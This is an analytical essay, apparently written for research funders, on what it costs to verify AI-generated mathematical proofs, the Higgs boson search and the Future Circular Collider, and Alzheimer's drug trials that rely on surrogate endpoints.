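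Bastounis and colleagues argue that the code gives no assurance that the manuscript is right, though they don't claim that the manuscript is wrong. They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing can require answers that no program can compute. That result concerns the worst possible texts. A competent specialist may still be able to compare one manuscript with its code by asking the author what ambiguous sentences mean. In this case, however, the argument has no human author who can answer such questions.

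### 722 manuscripts in October

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the model that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. They form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes companion arguments or alternative proofs. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, Hindustan Times reports, so the published families amount to about 9% of them. This is only a rough success rate, since OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish.

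About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the two related ones. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Retraction Watch, cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that it discovered the issues in an internal audit.

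Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If 42% of the 372 main results have a formal proof, about 216 don't. At one week each, checking those would take a specialist more than four years, and few specialists could judge more than a handful of them.

Mathematicians have responded by being selective about what they read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Treating them differently was sensible, because OpenAI had already produced important results that held up. But a reader who judges by the sender will also ignore correct proofs from unknown people.

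The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine prominent mathematicians who accept no payment for the work, advised OpenAI on the release. The group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The group had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, but OpenAI declined.

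### The Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the Clay problem requires a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims to have proved only the existence part.

OpenAI's models had a written proof on 9 September, but because of its length the company waited for a Lean version, which it finished 37 days later, on 16 October. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes these dates from the company's announcement of 26 October. OpenAI didn't publish the 1,147-page manuscript. It gave the material to five physicists, led by David Gross, who wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before they released it.

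On 10 November the five said they were satisfied. As Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains, they had checked that the theorem in the Lean code matched the problem. They published the code, about a million lines, and said they did "not claim to fully understand" the manuscript. Later in November, after much criticism, they released the manuscript too. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile post on the same blog, their assessments of its further claims, about the theory of the strong nuclear force and an extension of the Standard Model, are still highly incomplete.

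Critics dispute that the theorem in the code is the one Clay asked for. An earlier post on the blog, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, quotes a passage in the official problem statement that excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless the solver also establishes properties such as the mass gap. The post argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. Edward Witten, who helped write the statement, called the proof a "very important milestone", and his co-author Jaffe is one of the five physicists who approved it. Lean can't settle the dispute because it is about what the theorem ought to say.

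### Three things to check

A reader of one of these proofs may want to know whether the theorem is true, whether the written argument is the one the computer checked, and how the proof works. The effort needed to answer each of these questions has fallen by very different amounts.

| Question | What it took before | What it took in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the theorem true? | About 20 years of labour for the Kepler conjecture, including new software and libraries | 17 hours of computing for Navier–Stokes and 37 days for Yang–Mills, plus experts to check the formal statement |
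| Does the text match the code? | Less often in doubt, because people wrote the code from the text | About three minutes for an AI system to flag a mismatch, and much longer for a person to confirm it |
| How does the proof work? | Reading, talks and questions to the author | Much the same reading, without an author to ask |

Confirming a theorem has only recently become less laborious. Cook (2026) says in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Checking the Navier–Stokes result took about a fifth as long as generating it, whereas checking the Kepler proof took more labour than producing it.

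AI speeds up only part of the work of comparing a text with its code. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages they doubted, it explained the differences in a little over three minutes. They still had to confirm its answers by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. Translating the code back into English doesn't avoid this work, because somebody must then check the translation.

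Better software might help readers check whether a formal proof follows the written one. Coquand (2026), in *Unit*, presents a proof checker that records which definitions it looks up at each step, so that a reader can compare this record with the written proof. An unexpected definition suggests where to look for a mismatch. But Coquand acknowledges that even a perfect match can't rule out that the two proofs use different arguments.

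Understanding a proof may even have become harder for everyone except its author. A mathematician who found a proof used to understand it, and would give talks and answer questions about it. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes this as one of the profession's most important norms, and notes that people can now obtain an argument from an AI system without being able to understand or verify it. A funder who paid for a proof also used to get someone who could explain it, but now has to pay for that person separately.

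Much of a theorem's value comes from the methods used to prove it. Quanta Magazine points out that a breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules. Buckmaster hopes that insight into the equations will give researchers new tools for studying turbulence and lift. A Lean certificate establishes that the breakdown happens but doesn't provide those tools.

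### Choosing problems a program can check

A funder can avoid most of the reading by supporting only problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has assembled sets of such open problems. A problem of this kind usually asks for an object, such as a colouring of the lines joining every pair of 16 points in red, blue or green so that no triangle has three sides of the same colour. A program can check a proposed colouring by examining all 560 triangles, and nobody needs to know how the solver found it.

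A low success rate matters much less when checking a solution takes so little work. At DeepMind's rate of nine solutions from 353 problems, a funder should expect about 39 attempts for each success, but experts would spend no time on the 38 failures.

But the rule excludes a lot of important mathematics. For example, no suitable colouring exists for 17 points, and showing this requires a proof because there are about 10⁶⁵ colourings to rule out. One of OpenAI's August results concerns how quickly the largest possible number of points grows as the number of colours increases. No single colouring could establish that growth rate, just as no single arrangement of points could disprove Erdős's conjecture about unit distances.

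A funder could include such problems by accepting a Lean proof as the answer. Experts would write and check the formal statement before anyone started work, and would do this only once for each problem, however many candidate solutions arrived. Agreeing on the statement early would also help prevent quarrels like the one about Yang–Mills, since critics could object to it before anyone had an interest in the result. But checking the winning proof in Lean wouldn't make it readable, and the Leiden Declaration warns that questions suited to AI may get priority simply because they are suited to it.

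### Rationing expert attention

When no program can give a final verdict, an AI system can still discard many wrong proofs before an expert sees them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a method based on the idea that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one.

OSVerify splits a proof in two, and usually splits each half again. A language model, which always has the full text, looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in every part. Another call to a model then judges whether each suspected error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify repeats this judgement 16 times and rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error reaches a threshold. Nie and colleagues set the threshold so that the method would reject at most 5% of correct proofs, because correct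 solutions to hard problems are rare and losing one is a serious loss.

They compared this with asking a model 16 times whether the whole proof is correct and counting the votes. They used weaker models to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve, and withheld the correct answers.

| Test set | Wrong proofs rejected by voting | Wrong proofs rejected by OSVerify | Fall in wrong proofs sent to people |
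|---|---|---|---|
| University competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 52% |
| Solutions that AI models wrote, with expert labels | 69.2% | 84.7% | 50% |
| First Proof research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 34% |

The average fall is 46%. Further training of the model that judges the errors raised it to 57%.

How much a filter helps experts depends on the share of candidate proofs that are correct. Suppose 2% are correct and the filters work as well as they did on the First Proof problems. Without a filter, an expert reads 50 proofs for each correct one. Voting reduces this to about 34, and OSVerify to about 23. If half the candidates are correct, the numbers are 2, 1.7 and 1.4, so filtering saves little reading. Filtering helps most when few candidates are correct, but even then most of the proofs an expert reads will be wrong.

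These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using correct proofs from the same test set, and a funder with a new kind of problem may have no correct proofs to use. The improvement was also weakest on the research problems, which are closest to what a funder would have to check.

Nie and colleagues nevertheless used the method, with stronger models, to find an error in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and human experts confirmed the errors. All the main conclusions survived after corrections, but finding an error in every preprint suggests that many more of OpenAI's manuscripts contain mistakes that will waste the time of anyone trying to learn from them.

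### What a funder would now buy

A public funder has little reason to pay referees to check whether proofs published by AI companies are correct. The companies can write formal proofs much more cheaply than referees can read the manuscripts, so journals and funders can ask for a formal proof before anyone spends time on a result. Referees are still needed to check that the formal statement matches the claimed result, that earlier work is credited, and that proofs nobody has managed to formalise are correct. A filter like OSVerify could reduce the number of unformalised proofs before referees read them.

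As with Flyspeck, public money is better spent on formal libraries that later projects can reuse, especially since a mistaken definition can undermine many proofs. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that experts in each subject guide the building and maintenance of such libraries. It also calls for new publication formats that include exposition, and for universities and funding agencies to prioritize students and early-career mathematicians.

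Exposition is probably the scarcest of these. The estimated computing cost of the Navier–Stokes proof would pay for 40 to 67 years of a mathematician's work explaining results, at $150,000 a year. Young mathematicians could do much of this work, but only if universities count it when they hire. The Harvard report therefore recommends that universities change what they reward.

These are requests, and the summit had no money to distribute. OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. It has also offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. The workshops would rightly focus on understanding, but OpenAI has an interest in drawing attention to its most impressive results. An independent funder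 could start with the results that mathematicians are already trying to use, since explaining those clearly would save the most work.

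## The Higgs boson and the machine built to find it

In 1964 six physicists, working in three groups, proposed an explanation of how some particles get their mass. Their three papers in *Physical Review Letters* were two or three pages each. The explanation was a claim about nature, so reading and computing alone could not confirm it. Confirming it took 48 years and required the largest particle collider ever built.

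### What the 1964 papers proposed

In modern physics, particles carry forces. The photon, for example, carries electromagnetism. The most successful theories of this kind required carriers without mass, and the photon has none. But the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, acts only over tiny distances, which suggested that its carriers were heavy. Adding a mass directly to the equations broke the symmetry that made them work.

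The solution came from François Englert and Robert Brout, from Peter Higgs, and from Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble. They proposed that a field fills all of space and isn't zero even where there is nothing else. Force carriers that interact with this field behave as if they had mass, while those that don't, such as the photon, stay massless, and the equations keep their symmetry. Higgs pointed out that the field should also be able to ripple, and that a ripple would show up as a new particle, now called the Higgs boson.

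The theory didn't predict the boson's mass, which made the theory much more expensive to check. An earlier collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had ruled out masses below about 114 GeV by the time it closed in 2000. (A proton's mass is about 1 GeV.) The boson's mass turned out to be 125 GeV, just beyond that collider's range.

### Looking for a bump

CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 1994 and first switched it on in 2008. Nine days later an electrical fault damaged its magnets and shut it down for more than a year. Construction cost roughly 6 billion Swiss francs, counting CERN's staff and its share of the detectors, and European governments paid most of it. That sum excludes the 27-kilometre tunnel, which CERN began in 1983 for an earlier collider (Superinteressante, *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas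 do mundo*, 2026).

The LHC accelerates protons to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Two detectors, ATLAS and CMS, record what comes out, and about 3,000 scientists work on each. Roughly one collision in a billion produces a Higgs boson, which decays almost at once. About one decay in 500 gives two photons, and physicists can calculate the mass of whatever produced them from their energies and directions. Other processes make pairs of photons far more often, so physicists count the pairs at each mass and look for a bump in the counts.

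Suppose the other processes should produce 10,000 pairs in some narrow range of masses. Chance typically shifts such a count by about 100, the square root of 10,000, and physicists call this shift one sigma. A count of 10,300 is a three-sigma excess, and chance alone produces one at least that large about once in 740 tries. Particle physicists ask for five sigma before claiming a discovery, which here means 10,500 pairs. Chance alone produces at least that many about once in 3.5 million tries.

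Chance alone produces a three-sigma excess in about one of every 740 places physicists look, and a collider searches many places at once. If they look in 1,000 independent places, they have a 74% chance of finding at least one such excess when there is nothing to find. At five sigma, the chance is about 0.03%. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported a modest excess of photon pairs near 750 GeV. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain it, but by August 2016 it had disappeared as the detectors collected more data.

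The five-sigma rule protects only against chance. In 2011 an Italian experiment called OPERA reported, at about six sigma, that neutrinos sent from CERN had travelled faster than light. The main cause of the error was a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Separate teams built ATLAS and CMS to different designs, so the two are unlikely to share a fault like that. On 4 July 2012 both teams announced a new particle near 125 GeV, each at about five sigma.

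### Dividing the bill

Suppose each of the six authors had spent a year on the idea, at a present-day cost of 150,000 francs a year. Generating the idea would have cost 900,000 francs, and checking it cost 6 billion, so the verification ratio is about 6,700. A funder who favored projects with low ratios would have ranked the Higgs boson near the bottom.

But this calculation assigns the collider's whole cost to one hypothesis. The LHC has also searched for extra dimensions, new force carriers, and the heavier partners that a theory called supersymmetry predicts for every known particle. It has found none of these so far, but the searches were still informative. Many theorists had expected the supersymmetric partners to be light enough for the LHC to produce, and they have had to abandon or revise the simplest versions of the theory. The LHC has also revealed dozens of new combinations of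 known particles, as CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, pointed out in an interview reported in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026).

The cost of testing each hypothesis depends on how the tests are counted. The Future Circular Collider (FCC), CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, is a better example for this calculation because CERN has estimated its costs up to 2064. Lyon Capitale's *Projet FCC : 16 milliards pour le futur collisionneur du CERN* lists €16 billion for construction and equipment, about €18 billion for staff and €4.4 billion for operating the collider, a total of €38.4 billion. Suppose the FCC investigates 1,000 hypotheses, each of which cost €900,000 to produce.

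| How to charge for a test | Cost of the test | Verification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares among 1,000 hypotheses | €38.4 million | 43 |
| Equal shares, but each hypothesis counts as 20 tests, one for each possible mass | €1.9 million | 2 |
| Half of the total to the single most important hypothesis | €19.2 billion | 21,000 |
| Only the extra work of one more analysis (eight years of labour at €100,000) | €0.8 million | 0.9 |

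The machine is the same in every row, but the ratio ranges from about 1 to 21,000. Another choice is how to divide the cost of the tunnel. According to Superinteressante, the tunnel accounts for half of the construction cost, and CERN hopes to put a second, more powerful collider in it after 2070. Assigning half of the tunnel's cost to that second collider would reduce the cost of the first by €4 billion.

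A funder can decide without settling any of this. Before construction, the funder should compare the whole cost with the combined value of everything the machine might test. Once the machine is running, the construction money is spent, and another test is worth doing if its value exceeds the cost of the extra work. Rejecting the search for the Higgs boson because of the 6 billion francs would have been a mistake, as would approving a collider because each extra analysis costs little.

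### The Future Circular Collider

The first stage of the FCC would collide electrons with positrons, their antiparticles, in a ring 90.7 kilometres around. Its maximum energy would be far below the LHC's, but its collisions would be cleaner, because electrons, unlike protons, aren't made of smaller parts. Over 15 years it should produce about 2.7 million Higgs bosons and 6 trillion Z bosons (carriers of the weak force), according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026).

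On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council, which represents the member states, named this machine as its preferred next flagship project. The Council's president, Fountas (2026), writes in *Regrouping for success* that the vote was unanimous. The Council has yet to decide whether to build it, and aims to do so by 2028, after the laboratory's managers have worked out a funding plan (CERN, 2026). If the Council approves construction, excavation could begin around 2033 and collisions in 2046.

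Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* describes how the price of 15 billion Swiss francs might be met. The member states would pay half, and CERN hopes for €3 billion (2.7 billion francs) from the European Union. Private donors have promised €860 million. Zakon.kz's *Будущее мировой физики" с 90-километровым туннелем получило миллиардное финансирование* lists them as the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, and the businessmen John Elkann and Xavier Niel. That leaves about 4 billion francs to find.

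The EU's contribution is far from certain. Germany, CERN's largest contributor, supports the collider in principle but objects to paying for it from the EU budget. In November 2026 a summit on that budget, which covers 2028 to 2034, ended early without agreement. Fakti.bg's *A Lot of Money Is at Stake* reports that Germany wants to cut the proposed budget by several hundred billion euros more, though its chancellor still expects a deal by the end of the year. If the EU paid nothing, the funding gap would grow to 6.7 billion francs. CERN has a cheaper backup design with lower energies and two detectors instead of four, but it would save only a little over 2 billion.

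Some physicists, including the theorist Sabine Hossenfelder, have argued publicly for years that nobody can name a discovery the FCC ought to make. The case for the LHC was much stronger because, without a Higgs boson, the existing theory gave probabilities above 100% for some collisions at energies the LHC could study. Either the boson or something else had to appear. No comparable argument guarantees that the FCC will find anything new.

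Supporters reply that the FCC is mainly a measuring instrument. *Projet FCC du CERN* (Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin, 2026) states that the aim is to study the Higgs boson and a few other particles with unprecedented precision, and to look for signs of unknown physics. A particle too heavy for the FCC to produce could still slightly change how often the Higgs boson decays in a particular way. If a decay is expected to happen 1% of the time, 2.7 million bosons give 27,000 examples, enough to measure its rate to within about 0.6% of its true value if the detectors catch them all. A larger discrepancy would be evidence that the theory is missing something, even if no one had predicted what.

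This is a good answer to the claim that the machine has nothing to test, but a weaker one for a finance ministry, because the measurements may all agree with the existing theory, and nobody can say what that agreement would be worth. Thomson defends CERN's record since 2012 by saying that discoveries as big as the Higgs boson come only every 50 or perhaps 100 years. If they came at random at that rate, and CERN made all of them, a 15-year programme would have a 14% to 26% chance of producing one. This estimate is crude, but the case for the FCC can't rest on expecting another discovery that big.

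The margin in CERN's economic case is narrow too. CERN estimates €1.20 of benefits for every euro of cost, according to Lyon Capitale, but calls the figure exploratory. If the benefits were 17% lower than expected, they would only just cover the cost. Co-CERNés, a group of French and Swiss associations opposed to the project, expects it to cost €20 billion to €25 billion instead of €16 billion, and fears that it will take money from other research.

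### How physicists and astronomers choose instruments

The Council's vote came at the end of a planning exercise that began in March 2024. Physicists submitted more than 260 papers and debated the proposals at an open meeting in Venice in June 2025. A smaller group then drafted the recommendations over five days in Ascona, Switzerland. The Council had asked this group for a preferred collider and a ranked list of alternatives in case the first choice proved infeasible or uncompetitive (CERN, *European Strategy update reaches key milestone*, 2025).

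American researchers do something similar. About once a decade, particle physicists collect ideas through a process called Snowmass, and a panel called P5 then ranks projects within the budgets the government tells it to expect. Astronomers have the Decadal Survey, in which committees of the US National Academies rank proposed telescopes and space missions. NASA and the National Science Foundation usually follow its main priorities.

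These exercises make a field choose among its hypotheses while doing so takes only meetings and paperwork. A funder with no expertise in colliders gets a ranking from people who have it, and researchers who lost the argument have at least been heard. Fountas describes physicists fighting for their proposals "with passion" before they reached what he calls an overwhelming consensus.

Particle physicists can say which collider they prefer, but that doesn't show that a collider is a better use of €16 billion than, say, a few hundred smaller laboratories. Almost everyone who knows enough to judge has a career that depends on the outcome. According to Lyon Capitale, the French parliament's science office warned about this and recommended that the state find independent experts. A Swiss review in January 2026 found no major technical obstacle, but it didn't examine whether the project was affordable.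 A funder should therefore rely on a field's researchers to rank its instruments, but decide for itself how much money the field gets.

### Paying for instruments before ideas

Particle physics has long had more hypotheses than it can test. Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* argues that AI will put other experimental sciences in the same position, and that public money should therefore shift from ideas to shared instruments.

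The essay's case for public money is mostly economic. A synchrotron (a ring that produces intense X-rays for studying materials and molecules) costs more to build than any one university could justify for its own use, but each additional user adds fairly little to the cost. Companies will pay for AI systems that generate ideas, but they have little reason to build a machine mainly for others to use. A shared instrument is also less risky to fund than a single project, because it can test many hypotheses and doesn't depend on any one of them being right. The essay cites China, which is building more than 90 very large research facilities and more than tripled its spending on scientific equipment and buildings between 2015 and 2024.

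The argument holds only where a lack of testing capacity limits research. Suppose an X-ray station can test 500 samples a year and receives 400 good proposals. A second station would stand idle. If AI raises the number of proposals to 2,000, the second station would be busy, but its value would still depend on the hit rate. It would confirm 50 hypotheses a year at a 10% hit rate and five at 1%. Where AI produces many more ideas but worse ones, a funder may gain more from screening proposals better than from building a second station. A long queue of proposals that experts consider worth testing is the best sign that an instrument would pay for itself under the break-even calculation used for any other verifier.

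Many questions don't need a large instrument. A synchrotron can show the shape of a protein, but not whether a drug that binds to it helps patients. Even within physics, the first stage of the Future Circular Collider could not directly produce a particle much heavier than the ones already known. An instrument is therefore neutral only among the hypotheses it can test, and paying for it is a bet that these include the important ones.

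An instrument can also set a field's agenda for decades. The LHC should run until 2041 and the FCC's first stage until about 2070, so a physicist who starts a doctorate in 2046 could spend a whole career on one machine. Once a machine exists, the questions it can answer become easier to study, which may crowd out others. But equipment can also broaden research. Republic of Science cites Boudou and McKeon, who found that extra public computing capacity led researchers to study newer and less popular topics. General-purpose equipment like computers is less likely than a collider to narrow a field, because it can be used to study almost any subject.

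Republic of Science distinguishes its proposal from the "Big Science" of the late twentieth century, which went largely to astronomy, particle physics and space exploration. The proposal is for more applied equipment, such as X-ray stations and electron microscopes that cost tens of millions of dollars. This is the better version of the proposal because a funder who spends €16 billion on 400 instruments at €40 million each can buy the first 20, see which attract good work, and change the rest of the order.

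A collider offers much less room to change course. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometre machine in Texas, with the tunnel partly dug. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls that physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, were still sad about it when she arrived a few years later. The FCC's planners have included points at which governments can still stop the project, such as the decision in 2028 and the start of digging around 2033. After that, roughly half the construction budget goes into a tunnel that can't be used to test anything until the rest of the machine is installed.

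## Alzheimer's drugs and substitutes for long trials

Testing a drug for Alzheimer's disease takes years because people in the early stages lose memory and independence too gradually for anyone to tell within a few weeks whether the drug is helping. Companies and regulators have therefore looked for a measurable sign of the disease that changes sooner. The main candidate has been amyloid, a protein that forms clumps called plaques in patients' brains.

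### What a late-stage trial has to measure

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 tests safety, phase 2 tests doses and checks for early signs of benefit, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo in many patients. Recent phase 3 trials in early Alzheimer's disease mostly use a scale called the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then scores six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 to 3 each. The total runs from 0 to 18, and higher scores are worse.

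Suppose untreated patients get worse by an average of 1.5 points over 18 months, and a drug reduces this decline by a quarter. The two groups then differ by 0.375 points. But some patients barely change while others lose four or five points, so the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is about 2 points. With 100 patients in each group, chance alone typically shifts the difference by 0.28 points, nearly as much as the drug does. With 600 in each group, chance shifts it by only 0.12 points, and the trial has about a 90% chance of detecting the effect. The trial therefore needs 1,200 patients, or 1,500 if a fifth of them drop out.

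Each group needs about 21(*s*/*d*)² patients, where *s* is the standard deviation and *d* the difference to detect. Halving the difference quadruples the number of patients. Stopping after six months would save time but require a larger trial, because the difference by then would be only about 0.125 points. Even if the standard deviation were 1 point instead of 2, each group would need more than 1,300 patients.

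Prevention trials take even longer because most participants stay healthy for years. If 4% of them develop symptoms each year and a drug cuts that to 3%, researchers must wait for about 500 people to develop symptoms before they can reliably detect the difference. With 2,000 participants, that takes more than eight years.

A large prevention trial called A4 gave either the antibody solanezumab or a placebo to 1,169 people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms. Results reported in 2023 showed that the drug had not slowed decline after about four and a half years of treatment per person. Another trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, began in 2021 and tests the newer antibody donanemab. It was still under way in September 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026).

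### What candidates and trials cost

*Drug development in Alzheimer's disease*, a 2016 review, estimates that a drug meant to slow the disease spends about 13 months in phase 1, 28 in phase 2, 51 in phase 3 and 18 in the regulator's review. The whole process takes 160 months, which leaves about 50 for laboratory and animal work. Checking a compound in people therefore takes roughly twice as long as preparing it. The review puts the cost of one successful drug of this kind at $5.7 billion, including spending on drugs that fail.

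Failures account for most of that. Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, counted 413 trials between 2002 and 2012, of which drug companies sponsored 78%. The trials tested 244 compounds. Fourteen were still in phase 3, and one of the other 230 (0.4%) won approval, according to *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for “ex vivo clinical trials”*.

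The same article puts spending on Alzheimer's trials from 1995 to 2021 at $42.5 billion. If companies spent this evenly over the years, the 244 compounds cost roughly $70 million each to test. Estimates of the cost of finding a compound and preparing it for human trials vary widely, but if it is $20 million, the average verification ratio is 3.5. Most compounds drop out before phase 3, the expensive last phase, which lowers the average. For a compound that goes through a $300 million phase 3 trial, the ratio is at least 15.

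### Amyloid as a proxy

A proxy check is a cheaper test that stands in for the outcome the funder cares about. The usual medical term is "surrogate endpoint". Blood pressure is a good surrogate for strokes because lowering it prevents strokes and a nurse can measure it in a minute.

Doctors can measure the amyloid plaques of Alzheimer's disease by injecting a tracer that sticks to them and scanning the brain. In a long-term follow-up of donanemab, some patients had cleared enough plaque to stop treatment after a year, and more than 75% of them had scans that looked normal by 76 weeks, according to a Lilly executive in Psychiatric Times' *Developments in Donanemab With Brandy Matthews, MD*. Doctors can also use this proxy to guide treatment, stopping the drug once the plaques are mostly gone.

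The scan shows that the drug removes plaques, but this doesn't prove that the drug helps patients, because the plaques may be a by-product of the disease or may have already done their damage. US law still lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a drug based on a proxy that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, if the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA created this route, called accelerated approval, in 1992 during the HIV epidemic.

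### Aducanumab

In 2015 the American company Biogen began two phase 3 trials of aducanumab, an antibody that attaches to plaques so that the immune system removes them. Each was designed to follow about 1,640 patients for 18 months. In March 2019, Biogen stopped both because an interim analysis predicted failure. Seven months later it announced that more complete data had changed the result. In one trial, EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points. In the other, ENGAGE, they had declined 2% more.

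Biogen's explanation was that a rule change partway through had let more EMERGE patients receive the full dose. This was plausible, but Biogen proposed it after seeing the results, much as Harrison's supporters supplied his watch's rate after the voyage to Jamaica. A third trial could have tested the explanation.

In November 2020, the FDA asked an advisory committee whether the EMERGE trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten of the 11 members said no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June on grounds it hadn't asked the committee to judge. The high dose had removed more than half of patients' amyloid, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to predict a benefit. But amyloid had fallen in both of the drug's trials, and patients had done better only in EMERGE.

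Three committee members resigned. The Institute for Progress's *Proxy Praxis* (2025) recounts what followed. At a list price of $56,000 a year, the drug could have cost Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, tens of billions of dollars annually. Medicare restricted coverage, and a congressional investigation criticised the approval. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so nobody found out which of the first two trials was right.

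The Institute says that several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid doesn't reliably slow decline. That is a little unfair to the FDA, because some of the earlier drugs removed very little plaque and so were a poor test of the idea. But the lack of a good test was a reason to run another trial, and the approval made that harder, because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a study that may give them a placebo.

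### Lecanemab and the size of the benefit

Lecanemab, another antibody against amyloid, had a much clearer result. In its phase 3 trial, Clarity AD, 1,795 people with early disease received the drug or a placebo every two weeks for 18 months. Those on placebo got worse by 1.66 points and those on lecanemab by 1.21, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. The FDA granted accelerated approval in January 2023 because of the drug's effect on amyloid and full approval in July because of its effect on decline, so relying on the proxy brought the drug to market only six months sooner.

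Critics mostly accept that the difference is real but doubt that patients notice it. Some researchers put the smallest meaningful change on this scale at 1 or 2 points, depending on the stage of the disease. That standard is too strict for an 18-month trial in which patients on placebo worsened by only 1.66 points. A drug would have to slow the decline by 60% to make a one-point difference, and even stopping it completely would not make a two-point difference. The threshold also describes a change in one person, not a difference between the averages of two groups.

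The benefit is easier to judge when expressed as time. If decline is steady, patients on lecanemab decline as much in 18 months as others do in 13. To gain those five months, they need regular infusions and brain scans, and about 13% of them had brain swelling, usually without symptoms, compared with 2% on placebo. A larger trial could measure the five months more precisely, but it couldn't determine whether they are worth the burden and risk of treatment. The body that advises England's health service on value for money judged the benefits of donanemab too small for its price, according to Geo News' *'Wonder drug' could delay Alzheimer's symptoms for three years* (2026).

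The answer also depends on whether the gap between treated and untreated patients keeps growing. Geo News reports that for donanemab it doubled between 18 months and three years. This evidence is weaker than the original trial's, because patients on placebo could switch to the drug after 18 months. Researchers then have to compare treated patients with people outside the trial, or extrapolate from the earlier decline. Eli Lilly's *Lilly to present Alzheimer's disease diagnostic and therapeutic research at AAIC 2026* (2026) lists a talk on which of these methods to use.

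### Semaglutide and a drug against tau

Semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, looked promising on two cheap checks. In large sets of patient records, dementia was less common among people who took drugs of this kind, and animal studies suggested effects on memory. *Popular GLP-1 weight loss drugs linked to potential effects on brain health* (Gray, 2026) describes a review in *Science* that contrasts these findings with trial results. In November 2025, its manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, announced that semaglutide had not slowed decline in two trials totaling about 3,800 patients, although some biological markers of Alzheimer's had improved.

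Patient records are misleading when the people who get a drug differ from those who don't, for example because they are richer or see doctors more often. Random assignment removes that problem, which is why the trials were worth their cost. Stina Börchers, the review's first author, told Gray that any benefit may depend on starting before much damage occurs. She may be right, but testing this would take a prevention trial, the most expensive kind.

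The most encouraging result of 2026 came from diranersen, which targets tau, the other main protein in the disease, rather than amyloid. Associated Press' *An experimental Alzheimer's drug shows some promise as researchers hunt new approaches* (2026) describes this approach as markedly different from that of existing treatments. Volpe's *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (2026) reports that at 96 weeks, patients on the 60-milligram dose had declined 38% less than those who started on placebo, up from 26% at 76 weeks. The difference was 1.09 points, more than twice lecanemab's. Bone's *Investigational Alzheimer's drug slows rate of cognitive decline, study suggests* (2026) reports that decline in some cognitive functions slowed by more than half.

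This was a phase 2 trial, and 60 milligrams was the dose with the best results. When researchers test several doses and report the most successful one, chance tends to exaggerate its effect. A phase 3 trial of that dose alone would remove this bias.

### When a proxy is worth having

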